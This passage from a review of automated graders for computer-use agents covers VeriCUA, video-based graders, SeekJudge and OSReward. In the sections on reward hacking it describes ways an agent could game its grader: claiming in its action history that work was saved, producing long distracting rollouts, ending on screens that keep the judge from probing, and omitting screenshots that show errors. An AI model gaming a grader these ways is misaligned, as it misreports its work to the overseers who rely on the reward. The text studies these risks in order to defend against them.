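Some graders also look for evidence beyond the last screenshot. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes VAGEN, which starts with the evidence it already has, then looks back at earlier screenshots. If that isn't enough, it operates the computer itself, for instance to look at a file's properties.

VAGEN uses an existing model with a prompt, whereas *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader to decide what to inspect and when to stop. VeriCUA's Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, writes three to five criteria for success, and marks each one as met, violated or uncertain. A single violated criterion fails the rollout. If none is violated but some are uncertain, the Judge sends those to the Probe, a separate agent that may navigate the computer but is instructed not to change anything. The Probe has up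 to 15 steps to find evidence and return it with screenshots. The Judge can call the Probe at most twice.

The wording of a criterion can decide whether the Probe succeeds. In one task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program, but the screenshots didn't show that setting. The trained Judge's criterion named the setting and its location in the menus (Tools, then Options), and the Probe confirmed it in two steps. When the criterion stated only the condition to check, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

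Wang and colleagues first had the Judge imitate successful grading by a stronger model, then trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the Judge would be right with probability p from the screenshots alone and q after using the Probe. If it always reaches a verdict, it earns 1.7p − 0.7 on average without the Probe and q − 0.3 with it. Using the Probe is therefore better when

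q > 1.7p − 0.4

If the Probe would make the Judge 90% reliable, it should ask whenever the screenshots leave it less than about 76% sure.

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, so it doesn't suit this training. The Judge starts from whatever state the agent left. Rerunning the agent may not reproduce that state, and the Probe's actions can alter it. Wang and colleagues therefore grade each end state once and compare rewards across a batch of different end states.

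They then trained two copies of the same agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, on OSWorld tasks. One copy got its rewards from the trained grader and the other from the prompted version, which has the same design but an untrained Judge. They compared both graders' verdicts with those of OSWorld's own evaluator, a program that inspects the final state.

| During the agent's training | Prompted grader | Trained grader |
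|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the evaluator | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| False-negative rate | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Unresolved verdicts | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Rate of attempts to use the Probe | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Attempts to use the Probe that failed | 16.6% | 3.2% |

The trained Judge rarely used the Probe, so most of its improvement probably came from reading the screenshots better. The Probe mattered more in a separate test on rollouts from several stronger agents, where allowing the trained Judge two rounds of probing raised its agreement from 74.1% to 82.0%.

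The trained grader still disagreed with the evaluator on 18.6% of rollouts. False negatives and unresolved verdicts can account for at most 5 percentage points of that, so at least 13.6 points were false positives. The same calculation gives at least 10.3 points for the prompted grader. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training reduced false positives, which let an agent earn a reward for work that only looks finished.

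The agents improved slightly. The next table shows how many tasks each agent solved at least once in four attempts, calculated from the reported percentages. The 74 tasks involve several applications, and the agents never trained on them.

| Source of the agent's reward | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 123 (43.9%) | 13 (17.6%) |
| ZeroGUI, which reads only screenshots | 127 (45.4%) | 15 (20.3%) |
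| Prompted grader | 128 (45.7%) | 15 (20.3%) |
| Trained grader | 132 (47.1%) | 17 (23.0%) |

The trained grader's lead over the prompted one is four tasks out of 280, which could be chance. In both runs the agent received only a 1 or 0 for the whole rollout. If either agent learned to look more carefully at the screen, it did so because mistakes more often led to a reward of 0. The number of tasks solved isn't enough to show whether either agent learned this.

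### Graders that watch a recording

Some graders judge the sequence of screens instead. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn a rollout into a short video with one frame per step. Their 8-billion-parameter model predicts from the video and the instruction whether the task succeeded. To fit long recordings at high resolution, it drops large uniform areas and regions that haven't changed since an earlier frame, while keeping small changes.

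The model reached the correct verdict in 84.7% of cases and recognised 87.7% of the successful attempts, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. It can also locate where in the recording an attempt went wrong, which could help a trainer penalise a missed click without penalising the steps before it.

Most public recordings show successful work, so Song and colleagues created failures by pairing a good recording with a plausible instruction that it doesn't satisfy. Such a recording shows a different task done correctly, not a near miss such as a contact form with the phone number in the wrong field. The model probably learns more about near misses from the 23,000 OSWorld rollouts in their data, about a third of which succeeded.

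### Screens that look successful

Reward hacking is a risk with any of these graders, because an agent may learn to produce screens that only look successful. Wan and colleagues checked for it by grading every training rollout twice, once with the model that set the reward and once with OSWorld's rules. If the agent is really improving, the two pass rates should rise together. SeekJudge isn't fully independent of those rules, because before training the team used the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 rollouts to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's ratings into a score for the whole rollout. The table shows how both pass rates changed over 75 training steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three groups of tasks.

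| Grader that set the reward | Rise in its own pass rate (points) | Rise in the rules' pass rate (points) | Rise the rules don't confirm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

When an agent trained on CUAJudge, a grader that reads many screenshots at once, its score from that grader rose a lot, but its score under the rules rose only a little. It solved 25.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 31.6% for the agent trained on SeekJudge and 30.2% for one trained directly on the rules. Some of the rise that didn't show up under the rules may be real success, because the rules are sometimes wrong too. When a person reviewed 71 cases from another benchmark in which a strong model and the rules disagreed, the model was right in 48. But errors in the rules seem unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

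One cause may be the number of images. When Wan and colleagues added other screenshots from the same rollout to the one that settled the outcome, CUAJudge's precision, the share of the rollouts it passed that had succeeded, fell from 56% to 45%. Adding images of noise didn't have this effect. An agent could therefore gain from long, busy rollouts that distract the grader. SeekJudge never reads more than two images at a time.

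Text can mislead a grader too. *OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of graders and found that their main failure was accepting incomplete tasks, because their verdicts followed the agent's written history more than the screen. An agent could exploit this by writing that it had saved the contact. Several designs limit the opportunity:

- The video grader reads no text from the agent.
- VeriCUA's instructions tell the Judge not to accept words such as "Done" or "saved" in the action history as evidence.
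- *OSReward* trains its own graders by reinforcement learning specifically against false successes.

A grader that is accurate at the start can become less reliable as the agent changes. WebRL, a training method for web agents, therefore trains its grader on the current agent's rollouts, but Hu and colleagues consider robustness under long training an open problem. VeriCUA stays fixed while the agent trains. Its agreement was 4.2 points higher than the prompted grader's in the first half of training and 3.2 points higher in the second, a small drop that could be noise.

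Inspecting the computer gives more protection than reading screenshots, since closing a form doesn't change what the contact list contains. But the Judge has to decide to send the Probe, and it won't if the agent learns to end on a screen that leaves the Judge confident.

### Rewarding the agent's own evidence

An agent trained with a better grader may end up checking more, but none of the graders above measures whether it does. *SmartSnap* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training agents to complete a task and collect screenshots that prove it, with rewards for both success and the quality of the evidence. Hu and colleagues add that a lighter grader can then judge a few chosen screenshots instead of the whole rollout. To prove that it saved a phone number, the agent would have to reopen the contact, which is the check that milestone rewards may discourage. But because the agent chooses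 what the grader sees, it could learn to leave out a screenshot that shows a mistake.

A trainer could also reward the agent for judging its last action correctly, which improved recovery in the phone-screen experiment described earlier.

The correct answer has to come from outside the agent, or the reward could collapse as it did for the model that graded its own responses. A critic such as VisCritic could supply it during live training by comparing the two screenshots and checking the agent's statement against the result. The reward would also have to weight failed actions more heavily. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps in Wan and colleagues' benchmark were wrong, so an agent that always wrote "that worked" would be right about 91% of the time without looking at the screen.
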